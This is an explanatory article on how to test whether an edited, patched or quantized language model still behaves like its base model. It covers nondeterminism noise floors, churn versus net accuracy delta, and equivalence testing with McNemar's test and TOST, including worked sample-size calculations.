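# Testing whether a modified language model behaves like its base model apart from the intended change

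## What it means for a modified model to be otherwise unchanged

Developers usually modify a language model after training. They may correct a fact in it, compress it to run on cheaper hardware, or patch it after a user has gotten it to produce something dangerous. Each change has an intended effect, which is the behavior the developer wanted to alter, and may have side effects, which are any other behaviors it alters. To look for side effects, one compares the model before the change (the base model) with the model after it (the modified model) and checks whether they still behave alike outside the intended effect. This is difficult because "alike" can mean several things and because the base model's own behavior often varies from one run to the next.

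### How a model produces text, and where one can change it

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. The probability of token i is exp(ℓ_i / T) divided by the sum of exp(ℓ_j / T) over all tokens j, where ℓ is the logit and T is a setting called the temperature. The program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the most likely tokens. At temperature zero, the program always takes the most likely token, so the output should in theory be deterministic (*The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, 2025).

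A model's behavior on a prompt is a distribution over possible answers, and each answer is a single draw from it. If the base model declines a request 30 percent of the time and the modified model declines it 40 percent of the time, one answer from each provides almost no information about the difference.

A developer can change a model in four ways. The first is to rewrite some of the weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that the model learned in training. A steering vector leaves the weights as they are and adds a direction to the activations, the intermediate numbers that the model computes while it runs. Quantization keeps the weights but stores them at lower numerical precision. A filter around the model intercepts certain prompts or answers.

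How a model is modified affects how much of its other behavior can change. A changed weight can take part in the computation for every prompt, so an edit meant for one fact can also affect a request for a sonnet. By contrast, a filter does nothing to the prompts it lets through. Some methods combine the two. *SAKE* (2025) edits facts by altering activations, but only when it detects that a prompt falls within the scope of an edit. Otherwise, the model gives its old output. Side effects then come from the detector's mistakes. Loosening the detector made the edits reach more paraphrases, but also more unrelated prompts.

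### The target region

Suppose a developer patches an assistant so that it declines to give medication doses. The target region is the set of inputs on which the behavior is supposed to change. It includes "How much ibuprofen can my six-year-old have?" and the same question in Spanish, with typos, or inside a short story. The modified model should decline all of these, and do so sensibly. If it refuses but adds an invented statistic about overdoses, the patch has introduced a fault within the target region.

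Some prompts resemble those the change is meant to affect but ask for something else, such as "How does a pharmacist check a dose?" or "What does 'mg/kg' mean?" The modified model should answer these as the base model did. It should also match the base model on unrelated prompts, such as tax questions and requests for sorting functions, but this is much easier to achieve, so a test that uses only unrelated prompts is easy to pass.

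Researchers who edit facts in models first developed this vocabulary. *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (2022) defines the scope of an edit as the set of inputs whose correct answer the edit affects. For example, if an edit changes who the model names as British prime minister, it should also change the model's answers to rephrasings of that question and to questions whose answers follow from the new fact. Inputs that resemble these but fall outside the scope are called "hard" out-of-scope examples. *Editing Large Language Models* (2023) defines locality as the rate at which predictions on out-of-scope inputs stay the same after the edit.

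That number depends heavily on which out-of-scope inputs one picks. *Robust and Scalable Model Editing for Large Language Models* (2024) measured it for SERAC, an editor with a learned classifier that decides whether an edit applies. SERAC preserved the old behavior on 89.3 percent of questions about a neighboring subject, but on only 33.1 percent of questions about unrelated facts concerning the edited subject. The classifier had probably learned to treat any mention of the subject as a sign that the edit was relevant. A dose patch triggered by the word "dose" would fail the pharmacist question in the same way. Similarly, *PatchBench* (2026) points out that a model with a safety patch can keep its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, while refusing harmless prompts whose wording is close to that of the harmful one.

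The developer also has to decide which requests the intended change covers. If a model is modified to refuse questions about drug doses, for example, the developer has to decide whether it should also refuse to give a dose for a dog or to summarize a package leaflet that a user pastes in. No test can settle these cases. The developer should settle them before seeing any results, because afterwards it is tempting to count every unwanted refusal as intended.

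### Four claims that all go by the name "unchanged"

With the region fixed, the developer can claim various things about the prompts outside it.

The strongest claim is that both models write identical text when given the same prompt and the same random numbers. A single differing token refutes it. The claim has to cover every random seed, because agreement at temperature zero shows only that both models rank the same token highest at each step. For example, a base model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.55 and a modified model that gives it 0.95 both output "yes" at temperature zero.

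A weaker claim is that the two models have identical distributions, meaning that every possible answer has the same probability under both. Two particular runs may still differ, because two programs can use their random numbers in different ways. A single answer ordinarily cannot refute this claim, so testing it requires either many samples or the probabilities themselves.

A still weaker claim is that the distributions lie within a tolerance of each other. This requires a measure of distance, such as KL divergence or total variation, and an equivalence margin, which is the largest difference the developer has declared immaterial before testing. The developer must also decide whether the margin applies to each token or to whole answers, because small differences per token can add up over a long answer.

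The weakest claim is that the two models score equally on tasks the developer chose. It doesn't cover other tasks, and even on the chosen ones, two models can get the same total by answering different questions correctly. A table of benchmark scores is evidence for this claim, but readers easily take it as evidence for the other three as well.

Here too, "equal" usually means equal within some tolerance. *Position* (Ciaperoni, Di Vece and colleagues, 2026) defines a behavioral shift as a change in a chosen metric that exceeds a chosen threshold. In its invented example, a medical assistant recommends immediate help in 90 percent of urgent cases before a change and in 20 percent after it. That counts as a shift if the threshold is 50 percentage points, but a fall from 90 to 45 percent would not, even though a hospital would still consider the assistant changed. A report of "no shift" therefore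 means little unless it states the threshold.

Most changes to weights or precision rule out the two strongest claims. Those claims are realistic for a prompt filter if they cover only the prompts it lets through, and sometimes for two programs that run the same weights.

### Why exact equivalence is provable only for small networks

Ideally, one would prove a claim for every input instead of testing a sample, and research on neural network equivalence checking does this. *On Neural Network Equivalence Checking using SMT Solvers* (2022) sets out a series of equivalence criteria, because different applications may need different ones. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) uses two common ones. Two networks are ε-equivalent on a set of inputs if their outputs always differ by less than ε, and Top-1 equivalent if they always rank the same output first. Two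 networks can be ε-equivalent without being Top-1 equivalent, because a tiny shift is enough to reorder two outputs that were almost tied.

Deciding either property is coNP-complete for networks built from ReLU units, a simple and common component. Roughly, a counterexample can be checked quickly, but every known method for ruling out counterexamples takes, in the worst case, time that grows exponentially with the size of the network. Teuber and colleagues tested small networks for aircraft collision avoidance, handwritten digits and particle physics. Even for these, they consider Top-1 proofs over large parts of the input space typically impossible after pruning (removing some of the weights), because pruning changes behavior. They instead use a guarantee that covers only inputs on which the original network is confident.

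Equivalence is harder to decide for transformers, the design behind most language models. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) proved that deciding whether two idealized fixed-precision transformers are equivalent is EXPSPACE-complete, which under standard assumptions means it takes doubly exponential time.

These are worst-case results, and a particular pair of models might be easy to check, but current tools give little reason to expect that for large language models. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the largest network in this year's competition for verification tools was an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The benchmark for vision transformers used two models with 68,000 to 76,000 parameters and two or three layers. Qwen3-235B, an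 open language model, has 235 billion parameters, about three million times as many as either of those transformers.

In one useful exception, *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (Zhan, Xia and Hu, 2026) compares two programs that run the same model, one from the Transformers library and one from the serving system vLLM. Its tool matches the weights of the two programs, then connects their computations step by step with rewrite rules. It checks some of those rules only by random testing, so the result is not quite a proof, but the tool found eight previously unknown bugs that the developers later confirmed. Because the tool relies on the weights being the same, it can't be used once someone has edited them, and the two models have to be compared by running them.

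### The noise floor

Two runs of the base model usually differ. The size of those differences is called the noise floor, and a difference between the base and modified models is meaningful only if it is larger than the noise floor.

Two runs of the same model can produce different texts at any temperature above zero because the tokens are sampled at random. Taking many samples or fixing the random seed addresses this. Runs can also differ at temperature zero because of rounding. Computers store numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order of additions affects the result. For example, adding 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracting 10^20 gives 0, but cancelling the two large numbers first gives 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of that batch, which depends on how busy the server is, partly determines the order of additions. Other users' traffic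 can therefore change the last digits of a user's logits, and if two tokens are almost tied, this can change which one has the higher logit.

The effect on whole answers is large. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines, September 2025) describes asking Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature zero to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman, with each answer running to 1,000 tokens. This produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At token 103, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City", and further splits followed. The most common text appeared only 78 times, so two answers picked at random would differ more than nine times in ten. Comparing one answer from the base model with one from a modified model on this prompt would therefore very probably show a difference, even if the modification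 had no effect.

When the engineers replaced the routines with versions that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all thousand answers came out identical. The replacements were slower. In a separate test on a smaller model, a job that took 26 seconds on the standard server took 42 on the faster of two deterministic versions.

In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) ran fixed texts through a model with half a billion parameters, first one at a time and then in batches of 32. The most likely next token changed at 62 of 32,640 positions, or 0.19 percent. At all 62, the top two logits were within 0.05 of each other, which makes the odds between the two tokens about 51 to 49. Differences were much more common across whole answers, since an answer of about 120 tokens gives a rare change many chances to occur. When a fine-tuned relative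 of the model, running in a coarser number format, wrote answers to school mathematics problems, 53.8 percent of the answers differed somewhere between batch sizes 1 and 32.

The noise floor also depends on details that few people would think to report, such as text length. In one series of tests, 512-token texts showed no batching effect at any batch size tried, while at 256 tokens more than half of the positions showed some numerical shift. Testing only at 512 tokens would have missed the effect.

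Divergence also has causes other than batching. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) sends requests one at a time and studies the divergence that occurs when a server reuses stored work from earlier requests. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and type of GPUs also matter, most of all for models that reason at length before they answer. Rounding still matters when sampling at a higher temperature. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) finds that token probabilities vary between runs, hardly at all when they are close to 0 or 1 and noticeably when they are between 0.2 and 0.8.

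Testers therefore have to measure the noise floor themselves, using the same machines, settings and prompts as in the comparison.

### Two controls

The first control is to compare the base model with itself, using the same procedure that will later compare it with the modified model. This comparison should find no differences, and any it does find are the noise floor. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty ran every text alone a second time and got zero changed tokens in every valid run, which let them attribute the 62 changes to batching. The control can mislead if its conditions differ from those of the main comparison. If the base model ran alone last month and the modified model runs on a busy server today, the relevant floor in their results is 62 changes, but a control that ran the texts alone both times would put it at zero.

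A control that shows no difference has another weakness, because a test that cannot detect any change would also show none. The second control therefore compares the base model with a copy that carries a known, deliberate change, which the test should detect.

In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) wanted to check whether a company that hosts a model runs it as advertised. They set their threshold on honest runs of the model, in which more than 98 percent of tokens matched when the host and the checker used the same random seed. They then deliberately stored the weights in 4 bits, used the wrong seed, raised the temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 and simulated software bugs. With 300 tokens of output, their score separated the 4-bit model from the honest one almost perfectly.

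The temperature change was harder to detect. For one of the models, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the test detected it poorly when the honest runs came from two types of graphics processor, because those runs differed more among themselves. The test worked well on matched hardware. Greater variation among honest runs can therefore hide a small change completely, and without the injected change nobody would have known that the test was missing it.

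Ciaperoni and colleagues also ask for a placebo, to separate the effect of a particular intervention from the drift that any further training causes. For the dose patch, the placebo might be the same amount of fine-tuning on neutral text.

The injected change should be about as small as the smallest side effect that would matter, because a larger one can make the test look more sensitive than it is. A test that detects a 4-bit model may still miss a few extra refusals. For the dose patch, a better injected change would be a copy of the base model that wrongly refuses one border question in fifty. If we ask that copy a hundred such questions, once each, it will refuse none of them about 13 percent of the time (0.98 to the hundredth power). With three hundred questions, this drops to about 0.2 percent.

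## Compressed models that keep their benchmark score and change their answers

Quantization rounds a language model's weights, usually stored in 16 bits each, to a coarser set of values that fit in 8 or 4 bits. The rounding isn't intended to change the model's behavior, so any change in its answers beyond the noise floor is a side effect.

A quantized model can answer questions differently from its base model and still get nearly the same benchmark score, because a gain on one question cancels a loss on another. A small net delta, which is the modified model's score minus the base model's, is therefore weaker evidence of similar behavior than it looks. Developers who release a quantized model usually report the net delta, and they tend to describe the loss as negligible if it is a fraction of a point.

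### Net delta and churn

Suppose both models answer the same benchmark, and let a, b, c and d be the shares of questions that fall into each of four groups:

| | Modified model right | Modified model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Base model right** | a | b |
| **Base model wrong** | c | d |

Here a is the share of questions both models get right, b is the share only the base model gets right, and c is the share only the modified model gets right. The base model scores a + b and the modified model scores a + c, so the net delta is c − b. An answer flip is a question that goes from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Churn, the share of questions that flip, is b + c. The two scores give the difference between b and c, but not the size of either.

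In *The Illusion of Equivalency*, Rababah, Qamar and colleagues (2026) worked out how much churn is possible when two models have the same score. If both models score 60 percent, the share of questions that both get right can be anywhere from 20 to 60 percent, so churn can be anywhere from 0 to 80 percent. The maximum falls as scores rise. If both models score 95 percent, churn can't exceed 10 percent, so a net delta of zero is more reassuring when the base model's score is close to 100 percent.

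Churn misses some changes too, because a question stays in group d when the model swaps one wrong answer for another. Khan and T (2026), in *One Model, Two Precisions*, counted every changed answer, including these. They compared 6-bit and 8-bit copies of Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, on 8,398 multiple-choice questions. The 6-bit copy scored 49.8 percent and the 8-bit copy 49.5 percent, but their answers differed on 15.8 percent of the questions.

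### Where the flips measure came from

In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) introduced flips, answers that change from correct to incorrect or the reverse, as a measure for compressed language models. They tested six quantization schemes, which use 8 or 4 bits, on Llama 2 and Yi chat models with 6 to 70 billion parameters. On seven tasks, most of them multiple-choice, scores usually moved by 2 points or less, while the share of answers that flipped was often above 5 percent and reached 13.6 percent. For example, the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 lost 0.14 points on MMLU when GPTQ, a widely used method, reduced its weights to 4 bits. Its answers flipped on 6.49 percent of the questions, with about 3.3 percent of all questions becoming incorrect and 3.2 percent becoming correct.

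Two compression schemes can have nearly the same effect on accuracy but differ widely in churn. The same model gained 0.07 points on MMLU with GPTQ at 8 bits and lost 0.10 points with another 8-bit scheme, but churn was 0.43 percent with GPTQ and 3.35 percent with the other scheme. Results were similar for other kinds of compression. As the researchers removed more of a model's last layers, churn rose steadily while accuracy hardly changed.

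Compression can correct almost as many answers as it breaks, even though a four-option question has three wrong options, because a model's wrong answers are easier to change than its right ones. Dutta and colleagues measure this with the top margin, the gap in probability between the model's first and second choices. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on MMLU, the margin averaged 0.758 when the model was right and 0.434 when it was wrong. One 4-bit scheme changed 5.0 percent of the right answers and 13.2 percent of the wrong ones. Per 1,000 questions, the base model got about 632 right, and 32 of those became wrong. Of the 368 it got wrong, about 49 changed, and 24 of those became right. Accuracy therefore fell by only 0.8 points, while 5.6 percent of answers switched between right and wrong, which is the churn.

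The researchers then looked for differences that a user would notice. They had GPT-4 grade replies to MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions, on a ten-point scale. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 scored 7.43 before quantization and between 6.80 and 7.23 after it, and the loss was larger on the second turn. They also read the replies. When a user asked for only books published after 1980, the 4-bit copy included books from 1954, and when a user supplied the first sentence of a story, it began the story with a different one.

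The GPT-4 grades are weaker evidence than they appear. One quantized copy of the 13-billion-parameter model scored 0.35 points above its base model, which the researchers attributed to noise in the grading. Noise of that size could account for much of the drop in the larger model. All six copies of the larger model were also compared with a single base score, so if that score was too high by chance, all six would look worse. Even the 8-bit GPTQ copy, which had flipped only 0.26 percent of MMLU answers, scored 0.2 points below the base model. Some of the replies clearly fail to follow instructions, but the researchers chose which replies to present, and they call this part of their evaluation subjective.

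### The pattern in public records

Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, looked for the same pattern across published evaluations. Singh collected question-by-question results for 1,707 model-task pairs, each comparing a base model with a quantized copy on one task, and kept only the questions for which both models had received exactly the same prompt. The base models ranged from 1.3 to 405 billion parameters. Median churn was 12.0 percent and the median absolute net delta was 2.2 points, a ratio of 5.4. The median of the ratios for individual pairs was 3.85, excluding pairs with a net delta of zero.

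Newer quantization changes fewer answers. Median churn was 13.7 percent for volunteer-made copies of models from around 2023 and 4.8 percent for more recent copies from a single vendor. But the net delta shrank by almost the same factor, so churn was still about five times the net delta.

That ratio depends on the length of the test, so it can't serve as a general conversion factor. With churn of 12 percent on a 200-question test, 24 answers flip. If each flip were equally likely to raise or lower the score, the two scores would differ by about 4 questions on average, or 2 points. On a 2,000-question test, 240 answers would flip and the average gap would be about 12 questions, or 0.6 points. A longer test therefore makes the net delta smaller in percentage points, even though the modified model differs from the base model just as often.

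In 145 of the pairs, the two models had exactly the same score, but individual answers had flipped in 128 of those pairs, and median churn across all 145 was 7.2 percent. The most extreme case was a 4-bit copy of Baize v2 7B, tested on the 198 high-school geography questions in MMLU. The copy and the original each got 85 right, or 42.9 percent. But the copy missed 34 questions that the original got right and got right 34 that the original missed, so churn was 34.3 percent. Both models were right on only 51 questions and both were wrong on 79. If each had gotten 85 questions right independently of the other, there would have been about 97 questions that one got right and the other got wrong. The actual number, 68, is about 70 percent of that. However, equal scores are more likely to occur by chance on a short test, and Singh presents this pair as an illustration of how flips cancel, with far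 more churn than is typical.

The atlas, as Singh calls the collection, covers public records and is not a designed sample. It includes an older pair only if someone had submitted both models to a public leaderboard, and the vendor evaluated its own newer models. Many pairs also share a model or belong to the same benchmark, so the 1,707 pairs are not independent findings. A developer can't use the numbers to predict how much churn a particular method will cause.

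Singh also compared two 4-bit methods, GPTQ and AWQ, in a small controlled experiment on eight combinations of model and benchmark. Both methods use a sample of text to decide how to compress the weights. Drawing a different sample from the same collection reversed which method scored higher in five of the eight combinations. A developer who picks a method because it scored half a point higher may therefore be relying on a difference that came from the choice of sample.

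### When the scoring program changes the score

A benchmark can also mark correct answers as wrong. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the model writes out a solution and a program called an extraction filter finds the final number in it. Singh scored the same 1,000 answers from an uncompressed model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, with two filters from the same evaluation software. Accuracy was 0.232 with the strict filter and 0.566 with the flexible one. The model tended to write "$18" where the strict filter required "18".

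In a follow-up on 200 of the problems, switching from the flexible filter to the strict one turned 91 right answers into wrong ones and no wrong answers into right ones, a churn of 45.5 percent. Ten quantized copies of the model had averaged 28.7 percent churn on the same problems. This result comes from one small model and one formatting habit, but scoring the base model with one filter and the modified model with another can easily cause more churn than the compression does.

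Using the same strict filter for both models doesn't fully solve the problem. If both write the dollar sign, the filter marks both wrong, and the question goes into group d whether or not the numbers agree. Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Is Not Direction*, had a similar problem on MMLU, where their base model often started reasoning when the prompt asked for just a letter. The program frequently failed to find an answer, so they left MMLU out of that model's overall score. Reading a few dozen of the rejected answers is a quick way to catch such faults.

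### Do flips on close calls matter?

Even so, users may not care about these changed answers. Suppose the base model gives option A a probability of 0.51 and option B 0.49, and quantization reverses the two. A test that takes the most likely answer records a flip. But a user who samples at temperature 1 would already have gotten B from the base model about half the time, and will hardly notice a shift of two percentage points.

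Many flips seem to occur on questions where the base model was uncertain. In *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026) quantized ten models in five ways each and tested them on 13 social bias datasets. The base models' uncertain answers changed 10 to 20 percent of the time, while their confident answers changed less than 2 percent of the time on most datasets. When the researchers trained a model to be less certain before quantizing it, more of its answers changed.

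Changed answers on close calls can still matter, because the changes need not cancel out within every group of questions. On two multiple-choice datasets, 13 to 14 percent of answers changed even where the overall bias score showed no significant change. The figure was 21 percent on a set of conversations, but it is less reliable because a second model classified the replies as biased or unbiased. Across quantized copies of Qwen 2.5 14B, biased answers became 10.3 percent less common in questions about short people and 7 percent more common in questions about men. Hua and colleagues chose these two groups to show how much the effects can differ, so the typical difference is probably smaller. Still, an overall score would have hidden the difference between these two groups. Developers who know which users or topics matter most can compute net delta and churn separately for the relevant questions.

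High churn is good evidence that a model has changed, but only the net delta shows whether it has become worse at the task. Nikolić and colleagues tested 69 quantized copies of two recent models on tasks that included coding, mathematics and the use of software tools, and split the flips into gains and losses. If f is the share of flips that are gains, the net delta equals churn times (2f − 1), so it is zero when gains and losses are equally common. Among the copies closest to the base model, KL divergence tracked how many answers flipped but had no detectable relation to the overall score. This makes sense for code, where two very different programs can both pass the tests.

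Some churn may not come from compression. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) describes work by Blagojevich and Sunderland, who count only the flips beyond those caused by restarting the model, changing the batch size or switching to a different serving program. This correction matters most when the model writes a long answer. Dutta and colleagues found that a Cohere model scored 69.5 percent on GSM8K both before and after 8-bit quantization, with churn of 12.4 percent. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty showed in their batch-size experiments that rounding alone can change the wording of many such solutions. Some of the reworded solutions presumably end in a different number, so part of the 12.4 percent could have occurred without quantization.

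### What a right-or-wrong score cannot record

A model can also change a good deal without flipping an answer. In *BEFORE THE FLIP* (Saha, Roy Dipta and colleagues, 2026), 4-bit quantization of a model that answers questions about pictures flipped only 265 of 9,000 answers. Even when an answer stayed the same, the scores for "yes" and "no" could shift toward those the model produces when averaged image data replaces the picture. Such shifts might become flips on a slightly harder set of pictures.

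Accuracy scores also miss changes in wording and tone. The GSM8K filter extracts only a number, so a modified model can become curt, drop its explanation or lecture the user and still get full marks. Singh's atlas leaves out 33 pairs because their tasks have no right-or-wrong score, and its findings do not extend to open-ended writing.

Churn measures changes only on the benchmark's questions. Suppose a developer quantizes the assistant that had learned to decline requests for medication doses, and it starts giving doses again. If no benchmark question asks for a dose, the change adds nothing to b or c, and both net delta and churn can be zero.

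## Certifying that a difference is smaller than a stated margin

The 4-bit copy of Baize v2 7B had exactly the same score as its base model, although 68 of its 198 answers flipped. A standard test for a difference between the two scores gives a p-value of 1, which is no evidence that either model is better, but also little evidence that they are equally good. Because so many answers flipped on so few questions, the 90 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from about −6.9 to +6.9 points. The copy could plausibly score 5 points worse than the base model on a larger set of similar questions.

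In a test for a difference, developers assume that the models don't differ and reject that assumption only if the data would be surprising under it. If they can't reject it, the models may be alike, or there may have been too few questions to tell. Treating "no significant difference" as proof of equivalence therefore makes equivalence easier to claim when fewer questions are asked. To show equivalence, developers have to assume that the models differ by at least a stated amount and then find data that would be surprising if they did.

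### McNemar's test

The usual test for a difference between two models on the same questions is McNemar's test, which uses only the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. If a modification has no effect on overall accuracy, each answer that flips is as likely to be a gain as a loss. Suppose 30 answers flip and 20 of them are losses. A fair coin gives 20 or more heads in 30 tosses 4.9 percent of the time, which is just below the usual 5 percent threshold for concluding that the modified model is worse.

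The p-value is the same whether those 30 flips occurred among 300 questions or 30,000. But the modified model lost 3.3 points in the first case and 0.03 points in the second, which hardly anyone would care about. A significant result shows that a difference exists, but whether it is large enough to matter depends on the net delta.

*When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) recommends a one-sided version of the test for optimized models. Its null hypothesis is that the modified model is no worse than the base model. In the paper's experiments, the test could attribute accuracy drops as small as 0.3 percent to real degradation. The paper also suggests using it for changes that should be lossless in theory, such as a faster routine for the same computation, where a significant drop probably means a bug. For graded scores, it replaces the coin toss with a permutation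 test, which repeatedly shuffles which model got which score. These tests help catch damage, but a developer who finds none still doesn't know how much the test could have missed.

### Two one-sided tests

Drug regulators faced the same problem with generic drugs. A manufacturer has to show that its version reaches the bloodstream in about the same amount as the original, and a small, noisy trial that finds no significant difference doesn't show this. In 1987 Donald Schuirmann, a statistician at the US Food and Drug Administration, compared the practice of accepting such results with a procedure that uses two one-sided tests. That procedure, now known as TOST, became the standard for bioequivalence.

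Let Δ be the true net delta, meaning the one we would see on an unlimited supply of similar questions, and let m be the equivalence margin. The two one-sided tests procedure (TOST) separately tests the null hypothesis that the modified model is worse by at least m and the null hypothesis that it is better by at least m.

| Test | Null hypothesis | Conclusion if the data reject it |
|---|---|---|
| McNemar, two-sided | Δ = 0 | The models differ in accuracy |
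| McNemar, one-sided | Δ ≥ 0 | The modified model is worse |
| TOST | Δ ≤ −m, and separately Δ ≥ m | The difference is smaller than m |

The developer can claim equivalence only if the data reject both of TOST's null hypotheses, which is why *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) reports the larger of the two p-values as the overall result. Each test can use the full 5 percent threshold because at most one of the null hypotheses can be true, since Δ can't be both below −m and above m.

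In practice, one can compute a 90 percent confidence interval for Δ and check whether all of it lies between −m and m. The interval is 90 percent rather than 95 because each of the two one-sided tests leaves 5 percent in its tail.

The same data can show both that a difference exists and that it is smaller than the margin. In *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026), listeners rated the output of two models on a five-point scale. The 90 percent interval for the difference ran from 0.002 to 0.229. This interval excludes zero and lies within the margin of 0.25, so there probably was a difference, but one smaller than the margin.

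More often, both tests are inconclusive. Singh ran them on the public records of compressed models with a margin of 2 points, and 69 percent of the older comparisons and 78 percent of the newer ones showed neither equivalence nor a difference. Only 4.9 percent of the older comparisons and 17.2 percent of the newer ones passed the equivalence test, TOST.

### A worked case: GPTQ against AWQ

Singh's controlled experiment compares two compressed copies of the same model, as a developer would when choosing a compression method. For one of the models, Qwen2.5-7B, the copies were compressed to 4 bits with GPTQ and AWQ and tested on 1,000 GSM8K problems. The GPTQ copy scored 74.28 percent and the AWQ copy scored 73.70 percent, which is 0.58 points lower. From GPTQ to AWQ, 9.12 percent of the answers changed from right to wrong and 8.54 percent from wrong to right, for a total churn of 17.66 percent.

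These figures are averages over five pairs of copies. If they came from a single run, about 91 problems would have flipped one way and 85 the other. McNemar's test would then give a p-value of about 0.7, so there would be no evidence of a difference.

TOST uses the standard error of the net delta, which is approximately the square root of churn divided by the number of questions. Here that is √(0.1766 / 1,000), or 1.33 points. The 90 percent interval is −0.58 ± 2.19 points (1.645 standard errors), or about −2.8 to +1.6. With a margin of 2 points, we can reject the hypothesis that AWQ is better by 2 points or more (p = 0.03), but not the hypothesis that it is worse by 2 points or more (p = 0.14). The run therefore shows neither a difference nor equivalence within 2 points.

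This test couldn't have shown equivalence whatever the two scores had been, because the interval is 4.4 points wide and the region from −2 to +2 is only 4 points wide. At this rate of churn, a test needs at least about 1,200 problems to show equivalence, even if the two copies get the same score.

Singh also gives a 95 percent interval based on all five pairs, from −2.24 to +1.34 points. It is narrower because it is for the average of five copies made with each method, but a developer normally deploys one copy.

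Individual copies varied a good deal with the calibration sample, the text that guides the rounding. For each of the five pairs, Singh drew a sample of 128 passages from the same large collection of web text and gave both methods the same passages. On the GSM8K problems, GPTQ was ahead by 2.2, 1.6, 0.2 and 1.2 points with four of the samples and behind by 2.3 points with the other. Across four models and two benchmarks, changing only the sample reversed the ranking in five of the eight comparisons, including this one.

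Chance in the choice of problems could explain some of the reversals on GSM8K, where the test had only 1,000 problems. It is a poor explanation for MMLU, where each copy answered 14,042 questions. For the more variable method in each comparison, MMLU scores varied between calibration samples by 1.6 to 5.9 times the standard error due to the choice of questions. For Llama-3.2-3B, AWQ led with all five samples, but its lead ranged from 0.9 to 9.1 points.

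A confidence interval computed from one pair of copies accounts only for the uncertainty from the choice of questions. This is enough to certify the copy that will be deployed. To claim that a compression method preserves accuracy, the developer has to compress the model several times with different samples and include the variation between copies in the interval.

### How many questions the test needs

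A developer can make an inconclusive result less likely by working out in advance how long the test must be to reach a target power, which is the probability that the test succeeds when it should. For TOST, power usually means the probability of certifying two models whose true difference is zero, and a common target is 80 percent.

Singh uses the formula

n = ((1.6449 + 0.8416) × √churn / m)²

where n is the number of questions. A standard normal variable exceeds 1.6449 with a probability of 5 percent, which is the threshold of each one-sided test, and exceeds 0.8416 with a probability of 20 percent, which is meant to leave 80 percent power. With churn of 0.1766 and a margin of 0.02, the formula gives 2,730 questions.

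At that length, however, the power is only about 60 percent when the two models are identical. The margin is 1.6449 + 0.8416 standard errors wide, and the confidence interval extends 1.6449 standard errors on each side of the observed net delta. Both one-sided tests have to reject for TOST to pass, so the observed net delta has to fall within 0.8416 standard errors of zero. It lands above that range 20 percent of the time and below it another 20 percent.

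To get 80 percent power, each kind of miss may happen only 10 percent of the time. A standard normal variable exceeds 1.2816 with that probability, so 1.2816 has to replace 0.8416:

n = ((1.6449 + 1.2816) × √0.1766 / 0.02)² ≈ 3,781

This is about 39 percent more than 2,730. Singh's published table of test lengths uses the same formula, so all its entries need the same increase. Four of them, for a margin of 2 points, are:

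| Benchmark | Median churn | Singh's length | Length for 80 percent power |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 4.8% | 749 | about 1,040 |
| GSM8K | 7.7% | 1,184 | about 1,640 |
| MMLU | 14.0% | 2,164 | about 3,000 |
| All benchmarks pooled | 12.0% | 1,855 | about 2,570 |

The correction also reverses Singh's remark that detecting a difference takes more questions than certifying equivalence at the same margin. In the GPTQ and AWQ case, a two-sided test needs about 3,465 questions to detect a true difference of 2 points with 80 percent power, fewer than the 3,781 needed to certify equivalence.

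Singh's 2,730 is the right number for a developer who cares only about losses, because that developer needs only one of the two tests, the one that rules out a loss of 2 points or more. Statisticians call this a non-inferiority test. It can support a claim that compression does no harm, but not a claim that a model is unchanged, since an unexpected gain is also a change.

The number of questions required depends on churn, not on how hard the benchmark is. GPQA is harder than MMLU for the models in Singh's collection, but their answers to it flip less often, so it needs about a third as many questions. The churn figures in the table are only a starting point, because the GPTQ and AWQ copies had more than twice the median churn for GSM8K. It is safer to measure churn in a pilot run on the two models being compared.

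The number of questions needed is inversely proportional to the square of the margin, so halving the margin quadruples it. With churn of 17.66 percent, using all 1,319 problems in the GSM8K test set gives 80 percent power only for margins of about 3.4 points or more. A true difference between the copies increases the number of questions further because it leaves less room within the margin. If one copy really is 1 point worse, certifying that it is within 2 points takes about 10,900 questions.

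A test needs fewer questions if both models answer the same ones and their answers are compared question by question. For MMLU, Singh's formula gives 2,164 questions for this paired comparison, but 7,727 if the developer treats the two sets of answers as unrelated samples, because differences in difficulty between questions then add noise. Pairing requires a record of which answers belong to the same question. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) runs TOST on three run-level averages per condition, although each condition had 5,000 answers. The paper acknowledges that a paired test on the individual answers would have been stronger, but the records did not link answers across conditions.

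Adding questions until the interval fits within the margin raises the error rate above 5 percent, because each check is another opportunity to pass by chance. Developers who want to check results as they arrive need a sequential test, such as the one Richter, He and colleagues (2025) propose in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*.

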